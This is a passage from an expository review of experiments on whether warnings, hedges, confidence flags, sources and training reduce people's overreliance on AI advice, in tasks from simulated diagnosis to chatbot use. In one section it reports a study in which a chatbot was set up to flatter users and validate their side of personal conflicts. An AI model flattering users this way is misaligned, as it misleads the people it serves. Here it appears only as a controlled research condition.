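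Laughery and Wogalter discuss a product with the same difficulty. Most car seats in the United States recline almost flat, which is dangerous in a moving car because the shoulder belt no longer touches the passenger's chest. Manufacturers could limit the angle, but customers like the feature and a tired driver can pull over and use it to rest, so manufacturers put a warning in the owner's manual instead. Studies found that most people don't know about the danger. A proposed switch would stop the car from being driven while the seat is too far back and stop the seat from reclining while the engine is running. This would keep the useful function and block it only where it does harm, and abstention aims to do the same with AI outputs. However, a switch can detect whether the engine is running far more reliably than an AI system can detect whether it is wrong.

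Laughery and Wogalter also stress that the steps complement one another. For example, a power station should have a fence and a sign on the fence. In the worked example, a designer could withhold the 200 doubtful outputs and train the reviewer on the other 800. If training lowered l on those from 20 to 15 points and left g unchanged, the net gain would rise from 68 to 70. If it also lowered g by half a point, the net gain would be about 66, which is less than without the training.

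## Experiments on general warnings about AI error

Only experiments can show whether general warnings help people tell correct AI advice from incorrect advice or just make them more sceptical of all of it. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) ran three experiments on the same simulated medical task and reported how people responded to both correct and incorrect advice.

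### A simulated diagnosis with a biased AI

Participants pretended to be clinicians looking for an invented disease, Lindsay Syndrome. Each tissue sample was a picture of dark and light cells, and the more common colour determined whether the sample was positive or negative. In the easiest samples 80% of the cells were one colour, and in the hardest 60% were. Participants had to classify at least five of six practice samples correctly before they could start.

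In the first phase, participants classified 60 samples. Above each sample was a label, "positive" or "negative", supposedly from an AI system, although the researchers had fixed the labels in advance. Fifty labels were right. The ten wrong ones were all on samples with the same mixture of colours (40% dark and 60% light in the first experiment, the reverse in the other two). In the second phase, participants classified 25 more samples without labels. Five had the mixture that had been mislabelled, to test whether participants had learned to make the same mistake, and five were evenly split, with no right answer.

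In the first experiment, with 175 university students, one group read before starting that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another read that 80% were correct, and a third read neither statement. The true error rate was 16.7%. In the second, with 198 people recruited online, half first read a general warning that AI systems "are not infallible, they can also be biased and make erroneous recommendations". The third experiment, with 243 people, repeated the second and added a group that read the warning but worked without the AI in both phases.

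With two possible answers, every error on a wrongly labelled sample is overreliance and every error on a correctly labelled one is underreliance. The fourth column below covers correctly labelled samples that were as hard as the wrongly labelled ones. The last column sums the error rates for all the mixtures, so it may be off by a few tenths.

| Experiment and group | People | Wrong labels accepted | Right labels rejected (equally hard samples) | Errors on the affected mixture after the AI was off | Correct out of the first 60 |
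|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: "20% are wrong" | 64 | 13% | 7% | 7% | 57.9 |
| 1: "80% are correct" | 52 | 20% | 6% | 13% | 57.4 |
| 1: no information | 59 | 29% | 5% | 19% | 56.6 |
| 2: general warning | 100 | 17% | 6% | 14% | 57.6 |
| 2: no warning | 98 | 30% | 6% | 28% | 56.5 |
| 3: general warning | 81 | 32% | 5% | 15% | 56.2 |
| 3: no warning | 84 | 35% | 3% | 24% | 56.1 |
| 3: no AI | 78 | (4% errors) | (13% errors) | 6% | 58.1 |

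### Fewer wrong labels accepted, but not every time

In the first experiment, participants who read that 20% of the recommendations were wrong accepted fewer than half as many wrong labels as those who read nothing about errors. The effect was small by the usual standard, with group accounting for about 4% of the variation in errors (partial eta squared = 0.043), and it was significant only in the second half of the assisted phase. Uninformed participants followed the AI more over time, while informed participants stayed about as cautious as they were at the start.

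The general warning in the second experiment gave no error rate but still reduced acceptance of wrong labels from 30% to 17% (partial eta squared 0.039, p = 0.005). In the third experiment, the same message reduced it only from 35% to 32%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The average reduction across the two experiments, weighted by sample size, was about 8 percentage points. The unwarned groups behaved similarly in both experiments, so the discrepancy comes mainly from the warned groups. Participants in the third experiment also saw a notice that the AI was on, which may have drawn attention away from the warning, but nobody tested this, and chance could also explain the discrepancy.

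The third experiment is the only one that included a group working without the AI, and that group did better. They made errors on 4% of the samples that the AI mislabelled, against 32% for the warned group. Group membership explains 14.5% of the variation in errors on these samples, nearly all of it because of the group without AI. On equally hard samples that the AI labelled correctly, its labels reduced errors from 13% to between 3% and 5%. But overall, unwarned participants with the AI made about 2 fewer correct decisions out of 60 than people without it, and warned participants made only about 0.1 more than unwarned ones.

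The break-even rule from the previous section explains why. A correct label raised the accuracy of unwarned participants by about 2 points, averaged over all 50 correctly labelled samples, while an incorrect label lowered it by 31. Showing them the labels would therefore have helped only if the AI had been right more than 93% of the time, but it was right 83% of the time. Withholding every label would have worked much better than the warning.

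That result depends on an easy task. In earlier work by Vicente and Matute, people classifying such samples alone made errors on 0% to 6% of them, so they had little to gain from an AI. The researchers reply that organisations also use AI to save time or staff on work that people can do well. That is true, but someone deciding whether to warn radiologists or withhold outputs from them would need results from a task on which the AI can provide information that the radiologist lacks.

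### Errors that outlast the AI

Many participants kept making the AI's mistake after the researchers switched the AI off. In the second experiment, participants working without the AI misclassified 28% of the affected samples if they had not been warned and 14% if they had. The warning helped about as much in this phase as it had when participants were using the AI.

The evidence from the other two experiments is weaker, because neither the gap between 7% and 19% in the first nor the gap between 15% and 24% in the third was statistically significant. Vicente and Matute nevertheless conclude that the warning reduced the transfer of bias in the third experiment, because the unwarned group made significantly more errors than people who never had AI, while the warned group didn't. This argument is indirect, since failing to find a significant difference between 15% and 6% doesn't show that the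 warning brought errors down to the level of people who never had AI. The warned group made fewer errors in all three experiments, so the warning probably has some effect, but its size is uncertain.

On the evenly split samples, the warnings had no detectable effect in the first two experiments. In the third, both groups that had worked with the AI leaned towards its bias more than the group that hadn't.

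This carry-over also casts doubt on the assumption in the previous section's worked example that a reviewer decides a withheld case as if she had never seen an AI output. Here, unwarned reviewers made four times as many errors on the affected samples as people who had never seen the labels, even though the labels were no longer shown. A system that starts withholding a bad class of outputs after months of showing them may therefore get less benefit than the model predicts. Withholding them from the start would avoid this problem, because reviewers would never see those outputs and so could not learn from them.

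### Why this looks like sensitivity and may not be

The warnings in the first two experiments reduced acceptance of wrong labels by 13 to 16 points and hardly changed rejection of right ones. This appears to be a sensitivity effect.

But the task makes the two effects very hard to tell apart. People working alone in the third experiment were right on about 97% of the samples that the AI labelled correctly, so someone who ignored the AI would still agree with nearly all its right labels. If a warning simply halved the influence of every label on the unwarned group in that experiment, acceptance of wrong labels would fall from 35% to about 20%, and rejection of right labels, averaged over all 50, would rise from about 1% to 2%. That change would be pure scepticism, but it would look much the same as the pattern in the warned groups of the first two experiments.

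Telling them apart requires a task on which people need the AI, so that discounting good advice makes them perform visibly worse. It might also require that people have a way to check the AI's output. Participants here could look at the cells again and count them after a warning, but someone warned about a plausible paragraph on an unfamiliar drug would have to find another source, and may not bother.

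Warnings can also lower trust in a model that is fair. Gaba and colleagues (2024), whose work Vicente and Matute cite as a reason for caution, told people that such a model might be biased, and people became less willing to trust it. Putting the same warning on every system could therefore reduce trust in good systems too.

### "20% wrong" or "80% correct"

Vicente and Matute recommend stating an AI's error rate rather than its accuracy, even though the two figures contain the same information. Their evidence for this is thin. Participants told "20% are wrong" accepted fewer wrong labels than those told "80% are correct" (13% against 20%), but a direct comparison of the two groups in the second half of the assisted phase found no significant difference (p = 0.997). The recommendation rests on the fact that the first group differed significantly from the uninformed group and the second didn't,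 which can happen even when the two messages work about equally well.

Earlier results on framing are mixed. Vicente and Matute describe an experiment by Lacson and colleagues (2005) in which participants used an automated aid to search for a signal letter among other letters. They used the aid differently depending on whether they read that it was 80% correct or 20% incorrect. Kim and Song (2020, 2023) instead used the Desert Survival Problem, an exercise in judging what matters most for staying alive in a desert. They found that people trusted the AI less and were less likely to accept its suggestions after reading either statement than after reading nothing about its performance, and that it didn't matter which statement they read. This drop in acceptance could be pure scepticism.

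The participants' estimates of the error rate make it doubtful that these messages work by informing people. After the first experiment, the uninformed group guessed that the AI had been wrong 22% of the time. This was closer to the truth than either informed group's guess, yet the uninformed group had accepted the most wrong labels. The "80% correct" group guessed 35%, although the figure they had read implied 20%. In the third experiment, more than 80% of the people who worked with the AI said that they had noticed errors, whether or not they had read the warning. So people can know roughly how often an AI fails and still follow it. If a warning helps, it may do so by prompting people to look at the sample before accepting the label.

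Two other studies found little benefit from telling people about errors. Vered and colleagues (2023) informed participants of an AI's limitations and told them that they could contradict it, yet they still followed its wrong advice. A bad first impression of the AI did make people more reluctant to follow it. Vicente and Matute cite Kupfer and colleagues (2023), who studied automation bias in personnel selection, among others, for the view that informing users of errors doesn't reliably protect their decisions. In their own experiments, Vicente and Matute kept wrong labels out of the first ten samples so that nobody would form a bad first impression. Their participants therefore had a run of good advice to weigh against the warnings, as users of a mostly accurate product would.

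### Disclaimers on chatbots

*'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) tested an even shorter warning, one that chatbot makers commonly use, in a randomized trial with medical students who used ChatGPT for diagnostic reasoning. The warning made no significant difference to whether the students took ChatGPT's advice, according to *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of experiments on how people deal with false but plausible AI answers. The review doesn't report good and bad advice separately, so the warned students could have taken less bad advice and more good advice, though nothing suggests they did.

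Blanchard and colleagues conclude that general warnings are among the easiest remedies for an organisation to deploy but have the weakest and most mixed effects of those they reviewed. In their account, a warning works only if the user suspects that an answer may be wrong, checks it, and changes her decision because of what she finds. She may suspect an answer and still use it, or check it and miss the error. Most experiments measure only the decision, so researchers can seldom tell which step went wrong when a warning fails.

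In one experiment in the review, Spearing and colleagues (2025) tried to discredit AI as a source before people read false claims that an AI had written. People became more sceptical of AI in general, but the false claims influenced them as much as before. In an experiment that tested both warning and withholding, Bo and colleagues found that a persistent disclaimer could reduce overreliance but did not generally make reliance more appropriate.

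A larger experiment found a similar gap with a different kind of bad output. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied *sycophancy*, the tendency of AI systems to agree with and flatter their users. They had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns, and instructed the chatbot to treat the user's behaviour as reasonable and justified. One group saw no banner above the chat, and a second saw "This chatbot is AI, not human." A third saw a warning that the chatbot might agree with and validate them even when they were wrong, and a fourth saw that warning plus a sentence about the harm this does to relationships and well-being.

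The two explicit warnings lowered trust in the chatbot by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations and made it seem slightly less objective. They did not significantly change how strongly people believed they were in the right, or how willing they were to apologise or make amends.

This is good evidence against a large benefit, but it doesn't rule out a small one. Before collecting data, the researchers set 0.15 standard deviations as the smallest effect they cared about, and decided to count a warning as having failed if the confidence interval excluded an improvement of that size. Only one of the four results for the explicit warnings counts as a failure by this rule (the effect of the longer warning on willingness to make amends). The other three intervals extend to improvements of between 0.17 and 0.20 standard deviations, so those results are inconclusive by the same rule.

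The experiment also can't distinguish general scepticism from an ability to tell good advice from bad. Every participant talked to the same flattering chatbot, so nobody had the chance to reject good advice, and some participants may have been in the right. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues suggest several reasons for the gap. The warnings didn't change how understood and validated people felt, and that feeling may have persuaded them. People also tend to think that a bias affects others more than themselves. Another likely reason is that these participants had no way to check what the chatbot said about, for example, a quarrel with a sister, whereas the right answer in the tissue task was visible on the screen.

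### Labels that only say "AI-generated"

News reports tend to confuse labels saying that an AI wrote a text with warnings that the text may be wrong. Qazinform's *AI warning labels do not work*, for example, describes a study in *PNAS Nexus* in which 1,601 Americans read AI-written arguments about policies such as drug importation and the liability of social media platforms. The researchers told some participants that an expert AI system had written the text, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing. Support for the policies shifted by nearly 10 percentage points on average, and the labels made no meaningful difference. More than 90% of those who saw a label believed it, so the result isn't due to people overlooking or doubting the labels.

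None of these labels contained a warning, and "expert AI system" may even have sounded like a recommendation. The study also measured persuasion rather than overreliance. An argument for importing drugs isn't right or wrong in the way a diagnosis is, and a reader who changes her mind after a good argument has made no mistake. The study is strong evidence that knowing the source of a message does little to make it less persuasive, but it doesn't show whether people would have accepted fewer false statements if the researchers had warned them that some were false.

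In a single experiment, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues tested a plain banner that only identified the chatbot as AI and banners that described its fault. The plain banner had no detectable effect on anything they measured. The banners describing the fault changed what people thought of the chatbot, but didn't reliably change people's judgements of themselves. A null result for the first kind of message therefore can't be assumed to apply to the second.

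The EU's AI Act also treats these separately. Article 50, which Blanchard and colleagues describe as following a logic of transparency, requires that users know about the AI and can identify AI-generated content. Vicente and Matute explain that Article 14, on human oversight of high-risk systems, calls for overseers to understand a system's limitations and stay aware of their own tendency to overrely on it. A label can satisfy Article 50 without helping to meet Article 14.

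### Placement, repetition and habituation

People may stop noticing a warning that appears under every answer, which psychologists call *habituation*. Very little data exists on habituation to AI disclaimers. *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) reports signs of it in a survey of 52 people, who rated short advisory texts with no disclaimer or with one in small type at the end, in bold at the end, or in a banner at the top. Placement had no significant effect on how much people said the disclaimer had influenced them.

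That measure is hard to trust because, on a scale from 1 to 5, the disclaimer's average influence was 3.12 even when there was no disclaimer, compared with 3.40 when it was in bold. Todkar reads the low rating for top banners on texts about AI (3.11) as a sign that people had learned to ignore them, but the survey didn't vary how often people saw a disclaimer. One respondent said that the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limits, which increased their confidence in the information. If many people react that way, a disclaimer could increase overreliance, and this is worth testing properly.

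Vicente and Matute's results were mixed on how long a single warning lasts. Participants read it once, before the first sample. In the first experiment, those told of the 20% error rate stayed cautious throughout the 60 assisted samples, but in the third, acceptance of wrong labels rose from the first half to the second even among participants who had been warned. Repeating the general warning halfway through might have helped, but they didn't try it. Their second and third experiments took about 14 minutes, which is short compared with a working day. Keeping a warning in view may not be enough either, since the banner in the sycophancy experiment stayed on the screen throughout the conversation.

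Prior exposure could also have affected Kıyak and colleagues' ChatGPT trial. Medical students who already used ChatGPT, including those assigned to work without the disclaimer, had probably seen it many times. If so, the trial measured the effect of showing a familiar sentence again, and the effect on first-time readers could be larger.

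## Experiments on warnings attached to single answers

Unlike a general warning, a case-level warning marks which outputs to doubt, so the reviewer can check those and keep using the rest. In Vicente and Matute's simulated diagnosis, for example, flagging the ten mislabelled samples would have let participants keep using the other 50 labels. This works only if most of the answers the system flags are wrong.

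### Calibration

An AI system is *calibrated* if it is right as often as its stated confidence implies. Suppose two systems each give 100 answers with 90% confidence and another 100 with 60% confidence.

| Stated confidence | Right answers, calibrated system | Right answers, uninformative system |
|---|---|---|
| 90% (100 answers) | 90 | 75 |
| 60% (100 answers) | 60 | 75 |

Both systems get 150 of the 200 answers right. Flagging the 100 answers given 60% confidence would mark 40 of the calibrated system's 50 errors, but only 25 of the other system's 50, no better than flagging 100 answers at random. A developer who looked only at averages would miss this difference, because each system's average stated confidence is 75%, the same as its accuracy.

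Calibration alone doesn't make a flag useful. A system that attached 75% to all 200 answers would be calibrated but would give the reviewer no reason to doubt one answer more than another. Like Chow's cut-off, a flag only requires the system to sort the answers correctly, so an overconfident system that gave 99% for the first group and 80% for the second could still flag the same answers. The exact figures matter when the reviewer compares the AI with herself. If she would be right 70% of the time on the doubtful cases, an accurate figure of 60% would give her reason to trust her own judgement, but an inflated 80% would favour following the AI.

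Language models' hedging has been a poor guide to their errors. *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes earlier work in which the use of phrases like "obviously" and "I'm not sure, but" was a poor match for the models' accuracy. That work included GPT-3, so newer models may do better. Abstention also requires models to recognise when they are likely to be wrong. According to the survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), recognising the limits of their knowledge can help models decline questions they can't answer.

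### Knowing which answers to doubt

Even well-calibrated confidence scores may not improve decisions. In the first of two experiments in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020), 72 online workers used an AI model to help them predict whether people in the 1994 US census earned more than $50,000 a year. Half the workers also saw how many times out of 10 the model was right about similar people, and the researchers checked that these figures matched the model's actual record. The workers received training and some statistics so that they would perform about as well as the model.

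The scores helped people trust the model more when it was more reliable, even when they couldn't see its prediction before deciding whether to hand it a case. But Zhang and colleagues conclude that better-placed trust isn't enough to improve decisions, which may also depend on whether the person has information that the model lacks.

Suppose the reviewer and the AI are each right on 60 of 100 doubtful cases. If they make the same mistakes, their answers are identical, so it doesn't matter whose she uses. If their mistakes are unrelated, they disagree on about 48 cases, and she is right on 24 of those while the AI is right on the other 24. Replacing all the AI's answers with her own therefore gains nothing. To gain, she would have to tell which 24 she is right on, and a flag that marks all 100 cases as doubtful doesn't help her do that.

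A much larger experiment with a language model found a similar gap between judgement and performance. Welsch (2026), in *Beyond "ChatGPT Can Make Mistakes"*, had 917 people work on 12 planning and organising problems. One group used an ordinary LLM assistant. The other groups had one of four additions:

- a reliability card for each task
- contrasting replies
- pause points
- reflection after each problem

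The card is the closest of these to a case-level warning. Users who see contrasting replies can notice the disagreement, while users who pause and reflect have to find their own reasons for doubt.

Reliability cards and contrasting replies made people less overconfident and their estimates more accurate. Welsch does not attribute these gains to the other two additions, pause points and reflection, and did not establish that any of the four improved performance on the problems. Performance may still have improved slightly, but the additions clearly changed people's judgement more than their performance.

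A possible reason is that people learned which problems were hard without learning whether their own answers to them were right. That could explain why the cards and contrasting replies improved the match between people's confidence and their success across all the problems together, while the experiment did not establish an average improvement within a single problem. For example, someone who reads that the assistant is unreliable at scheduling may rightly lower her confidence in her schedule and still not see which appointment is in the wrong place.

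People may also see too little of the AI's work to notice its errors. In an earlier study involving Welsch, about 500 people did logical reasoning tasks from the US law school admission test, and half of the people used AI. According to Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, most users rarely prompted ChatGPT more than once per question, even though the researchers offered them extra pay for judging their own performance accurately. Contrasting replies would let users compare answers, which they can't do when they read only one.

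Changing how people work may improve performance more than changing how confident they feel. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026), an experiment with 297 people, found that structured support for thinking about the task improved the quality of AI-assisted writing. After the first task, people without this support rated themselves lower than before on breaking a task into steps (3.24, down from 3.83), while people with it stayed at about 4. They also found the AI less helpful. The result isn't evidence for warnings on single answers, because the scaffolds don't mark any answer as doubtful.

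### "I'm not sure, but..."

Kim, Liao and colleagues tested hedges with 404 participants, who answered eight hard yes-or-no medical questions and could use any resource they liked. Three groups also saw replies presented as coming from an AI search engine. The researchers had taken these replies from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing and lightly edited them. Four of the eight were right.

One of these groups saw the replies without hedges. In another, half the replies opened with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me", and in the third, half opened with an impersonal one such as "There is uncertainty, but it seems like". The researchers chose the hedged replies at random, so the hedges were unrelated to the errors. The percentages below are estimates from their statistical models.

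| Group and type of reply | Same answer as the AI | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 58% | 78% | 65% |
| AI without hedges | 81% | 89% | 33% |
| First-person group, hedged replies | 73% | 89% | 52% |
| First-person group, other replies | 80% | 92% | 44% |
| Impersonal group, hedged replies | 71% | 83% | 48% |
| Impersonal group, other replies | 85% | 95% | 33% |

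Across all eight questions, first-person hedges reduced agreement with the AI from 80.9% to 74.8% and raised accuracy from 63.9% to 72.8%. Impersonal hedges produced smaller changes, to 77.6% agreement and 67.9% accuracy, and neither change was statistically significant.

The improvement came from the questions the AI got wrong. People who saw no hedges accepted 67% of wrong replies, while people who saw a first-person hedge on a wrong reply accepted 48%. Acceptance of correct replies was 89% in both cases but fell to 83% with impersonal hedges. Kim and colleagues present this breakdown as exploratory, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain.

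First-person hedges lowered the break-even point, the share of replies the AI must get right to be worth showing, from about 75% to about 57%. Without hedges, a right reply raised accuracy by about 11 points compared with having no AI, and a wrong one lowered it by about 32. In the first-person group, averaged over replies with and without hedges, a right reply raised accuracy by about 13 points and a wrong one lowered it by about 17. The AI was right only half the time, so people without it still did best, with 74.2% correct.

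This is a sensitivity effect, which is surprising because the hedges carried no information about which replies were wrong. The hedges seem to have prompted some people to check, which probably helped them tell right replies from wrong ones. People in the first-person group reported doing their own internet search on 34% of the questions with a hedged reply and 23% of the others. They were also less likely to say that they had based their answer on the AI. Hedges from a calibrated system should work better, because they would prompt checks mostly where the errors are. Hedges may help much less when there is nothing to look up, as with many planning problems.

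How people interpret a hedge may also affect whether they check the answer. Of the 186 participants who saw hedges, 102 thought the AI had been unable to answer that particular question properly. A few suspected that the company wanted to avoid liability or make the system seem more human, and someone who believes that has little reason to check the answer. Of those who saw first-person hedges, 21% attributed them to the AI's own limitations, against 7% of those who saw other hedges, which might be why first-person hedges had stronger effects. These hedges also made people less willing to use the system, which would be a drawback if it were usually right.

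Later work supports the claim that expressed uncertainty improves people's judgement of an AI. Research led by the cognitive scientist Mark Steyvers found that people generally overestimate the accuracy of LLM answers, and that wording that expresses uncertainty can help them gauge it (UC Irvine, 2025). Welsch's reliability cards had a similar benefit. The evidence on decisions is less consistent, because Kim and colleagues found a gain in performance and Welsch did not. The two experiments used different tasks and warnings, so the later result doesn't overturn the earlier one.

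### Sources and contradictions

If hedges help by prompting people to check, making checking easier should also help. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people eight obscure factual questions each, with answers from a fictional LLM called Theta. Half of the answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, three clickable sources, both or neither.

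| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67% | 78% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% |
| Explanation and sources | 80% | 77% |

People accepted more wrong answers than right ones when they saw only the answer, because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Explanations increased acceptance of every kind of answer. Sources increased acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones, reducing both overreliance and underreliance, which few warnings have done.

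Adding an explanation to the sources raised acceptance of right answers by 6.5 points and of wrong answers by 8.7 points. On these figures, showing sources alone gives better decisions only if the AI is right less than about 57% of the time. For a mostly accurate system, showing both would be better, although people would accept more of its errors.

Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source. When the AI's answer was wrong, people got the question right 37% of the time if they opened a source and 24% of the time if they didn't. Some of this gap may exist because more careful people open more sources. People spent an average of 2.1 minutes on questions where they opened a source and 1.1 minutes on questions where they didn't.

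The sources in this experiment were real, relevant and mostly accurate. Some participants said that the mere presence of sources made an answer more credible, so invented or irrelevant links could well increase overreliance. Kim and colleagues raised this possibility but didn't test it.

Contradictions inside an answer can also reveal an error. In one explanation, the AI claimed that more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, then gave the populations as about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share about half. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction. People accepted these answers 70% of the time, compared with 83% for wrong answers with consistent explanations. Some of the difference may be due to the questions themselves, because the contradictory and consistent explanations accompanied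 different questions. None of the explanations for right answers contained a contradiction, so the experiment didn't measure how often people would reject a right answer because its explanation contained one.

Seven in ten people still accepted an answer that they could have refuted with a quick division. Kim and colleagues suggest having software detect and highlight contradictions. These case-level warnings wouldn't depend on the model's confidence, so they could mark some errors that a confidence score misses.

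### Confident errors

A calibrated system still makes confident errors. In the example at the start of this section, 10 of the system's 100 answers with 90% confidence are wrong, and flagging only the 60% group leaves those errors unmarked. Flagging the 90% group too would mark every answer, which amounts to a general warning.

As an AI becomes more accurate, confident errors can make up a larger share of its mistakes. Suppose the calibrated system improves so that it gives 90% confidence to 190 of the 200 answers and 60% to the other ten. It now makes 23 errors instead of 50, but the flag marks only four of them, so the reviewer has to catch the other 19 without a warning.

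People often accept wrong AI answers when nothing marks them as unreliable. Futurism's *Alarming Study Finds That Most People Just Do What ChatGPT Tells Them* describes an experiment by Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave in which 359 people could consult a chatbot on reasoning and knowledge questions. They followed its right advice 92.7% of the time and its wrong advice 79.8% of the time, so they had only a limited ability to detect errors without a warning. Attaching sources to every answer might help, because reviewers can check them however confident the system is.

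### Undeserved trust in unflagged answers

Flagging some answers could also make people less careful with the others, because they may take the absence of a flag as a sign of confidence. People already infer confidence when an AI doesn't state it. In research from the University of Waterloo and University College London, described in Ракурс's *Люди переоцінюють надійність відповідей штучного інтелекту, встановили учені*, participants judged an AI to be more confident when it answered quickly or when they believed it to be capable, even if that belief had no basis. A participant in Kim and colleagues' 2024 experiment wrote, "If the AI seemed confident I assumed he was correct most of the time."

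A reviewer should be more willing to accept the calibrated system's unflagged answers, because 90% of them are right, compared with 75% of all its answers. This extra trust does harm if it leads her to skip checks that would have caught the remaining errors.

A direct test would show two groups the same unflagged wrong answers and flag other answers for only one group. The 2024 experiment comes close, because one group saw no hedges and the other two saw them on half the replies. Since the hedges were random, replies without one were no more reliable than the rest and did not deserve extra trust.

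The impersonal group accepted 67% of the wrong replies that had no hedge, about the same as people who never saw hedges. The first-person group accepted only 56%, so the hedges seem to have made them more careful with unhedged replies too. However, the impersonal group agreed with unhedged replies slightly more often overall (85% against 81%), mainly because they accepted more of the right ones. These figures come from separate statistical models, so small differences between them mean little.

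The result is reassuring about brief use, but participants answered only eight questions in about 20 minutes. Half the replies contained hedges, which probably kept people doubtful. A reviewer who sees a flag on one answer in fifty, and finds over several months that the unflagged answers are nearly always right, has much more reason to stop checking them.

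## Experiments on training reviewers

Reviewers have to notice the AI's confident errors themselves, and training them before they start work might help by teaching them how the AI fails. Researchers have tried telling people facts about AI error, teaching them AI literacy in longer lessons, and letting them encounter the AI's failures in practice.

One sentence can tell reviewers how often an AI is wrong. In Vicente and Matute's first experiment, stating a 20% error rate more than halved acceptance of wrong labels. Training takes longer, so it ought to achieve something that a sentence doesn't, such as helping people recognise which outputs are wrong.

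### Lessons in AI literacy

*Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) tested a lesson in which people role-played the training of a language model. Participants scored higher than a control group on an AI literacy scale (55.2 against 51.4), with the largest gain on data literacy. But they scored about the same as the control group on two persuasion items, one about recognising AI persuasion (5.53 against 5.42) and one about influence (5.50 against 5.37). So people can learn more about how AI works without becoming noticeably better at recognising when it is steering them. Because a literacy scale doesn't measure people's decisions, these scores can't show whether the lesson reduced overreliance.

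People can understand a system's weakness and still not act on it. In *Misplaced Trust* (2020), participants followed an incorrect recommendation even though they could usually do the task correctly alone, saw information pointing to very low system confidence, and had the expertise to understand it. They did disregard incorrect recommendations more often than correct ones, so they weren't following the system blindly. The online scenarios had no real consequences, and people may be more careful when a mistake matters.

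A lesson can also cover the task instead of AI in general. *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (2020) used an AI model's own patterns to teach online workers how to spot fake hotel reviews. In its second experiment, people trusted the model's correct predictions more than its incorrect ones. People without a tutorial might do the same, so this alone isn't evidence that the tutorial worked. Participants found the tutorial useful but couldn't understand why certain words pointed to a fake. Someone who has memorised a pattern without understanding it will struggle to tell when the model is misapplying it.

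### Physicians with 20 hours of training

The best-known recent trial, a randomized test of automation bias in physicians, involved much longer training. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes the plan, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. The 44 participants, all in Pakistan, had completed a 20-hour course on what LLMs can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically.

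Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the physicians were offered error-free recommendations. For the other half, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. About 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

Physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases respectively. After statistical adjustment, the differences were 14 points for reasoning and 18 for first-choice diagnosis. The flawed group's advice contained errors in only three of the six cases. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the unadjusted gap in first-choice diagnosis was about 29 points on the cases with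 errors.

Physicians with 20 hours of training still did considerably worse when the advice was wrong, but the trial can't show whether the training had an effect, because every participant had taken the course. Untrained physicians might have lost the same 29 points on the altered cases, or they might have lost 50. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, a related trial with 60 participants, has the same limitation because all of them were trained. To measure a course's effect, a trial would have to assign some physicians to take it and others not to, and then give both groups flawed advice.

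The trial also lacked a group working without AI, so it is hard to say how much of the gap is overreliance. The comparison group had correct advice on every case, which probably helped. On the same assumption, the other group's first-choice diagnoses were right about 62% of the time on the altered cases. If these physicians would have got 80% right alone, correct advice raised accuracy by about 11 points and wrong advice lowered it by about 18. If they would have got 62% right alone, wrong advice did no harm, and the whole gap came from the correct advice that the comparison group received. Qazi and colleagues attribute the gap to automation bias, which is probably part of the explanation, but their design can't separate it from the benefit of correct advice.

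### Hearing about failures and experiencing them

Researchers studying older kinds of automation compared these two forms of training directly. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) had 24 engineering students run a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The aid could miss a fault or misdiagnose one.

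The students attended two four-hour sessions. Everyone heard that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. During practice, half of them worked with an aid that caught all ten faults, and the other half with one that missed two. All the students then ran the system for 100 minutes, during which the aid handled nine faults correctly and did not report the tenth. Of the students who had only heard about failures, 80% overlooked that fault, compared with 18% of those who had experienced missed faults in practice.

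When the aid missed another fault soon afterwards, the figures were 22% and 18%. A single failure during the test apparently made the informed students almost as watchful as the others. The groups had only about a dozen people each, but the first difference is large enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance.

The aid then gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74% of the students followed it, split almost equally between the two groups. Experience with a silent alarm had not made students more careful about diagnoses. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hueper (2006) that found the reverse. Students who had experienced wrong diagnoses checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but didn't monitor the system more closely while the aid was silent.

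These students didn't start distrusting everything the aid did, which is encouraging. But the benefit didn't transfer even between two functions of the same aid, so transfer to a different AI or task seems doubtful. A lawyer who has practised spotting invented citations might still miss a real citation that doesn't support the argument, unless her training also included that kind of error.

In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010) used a later version of the simulation with 88 students. The students practised finding faults by hand for about four hours and had to pass a test on another day. All heard that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and that they should always cross-check its diagnoses. The aid's first diagnosis in the main session was wrong for half the students. It then gave everyone 5 or 20 correct diagnoses, followed by a wrong one.

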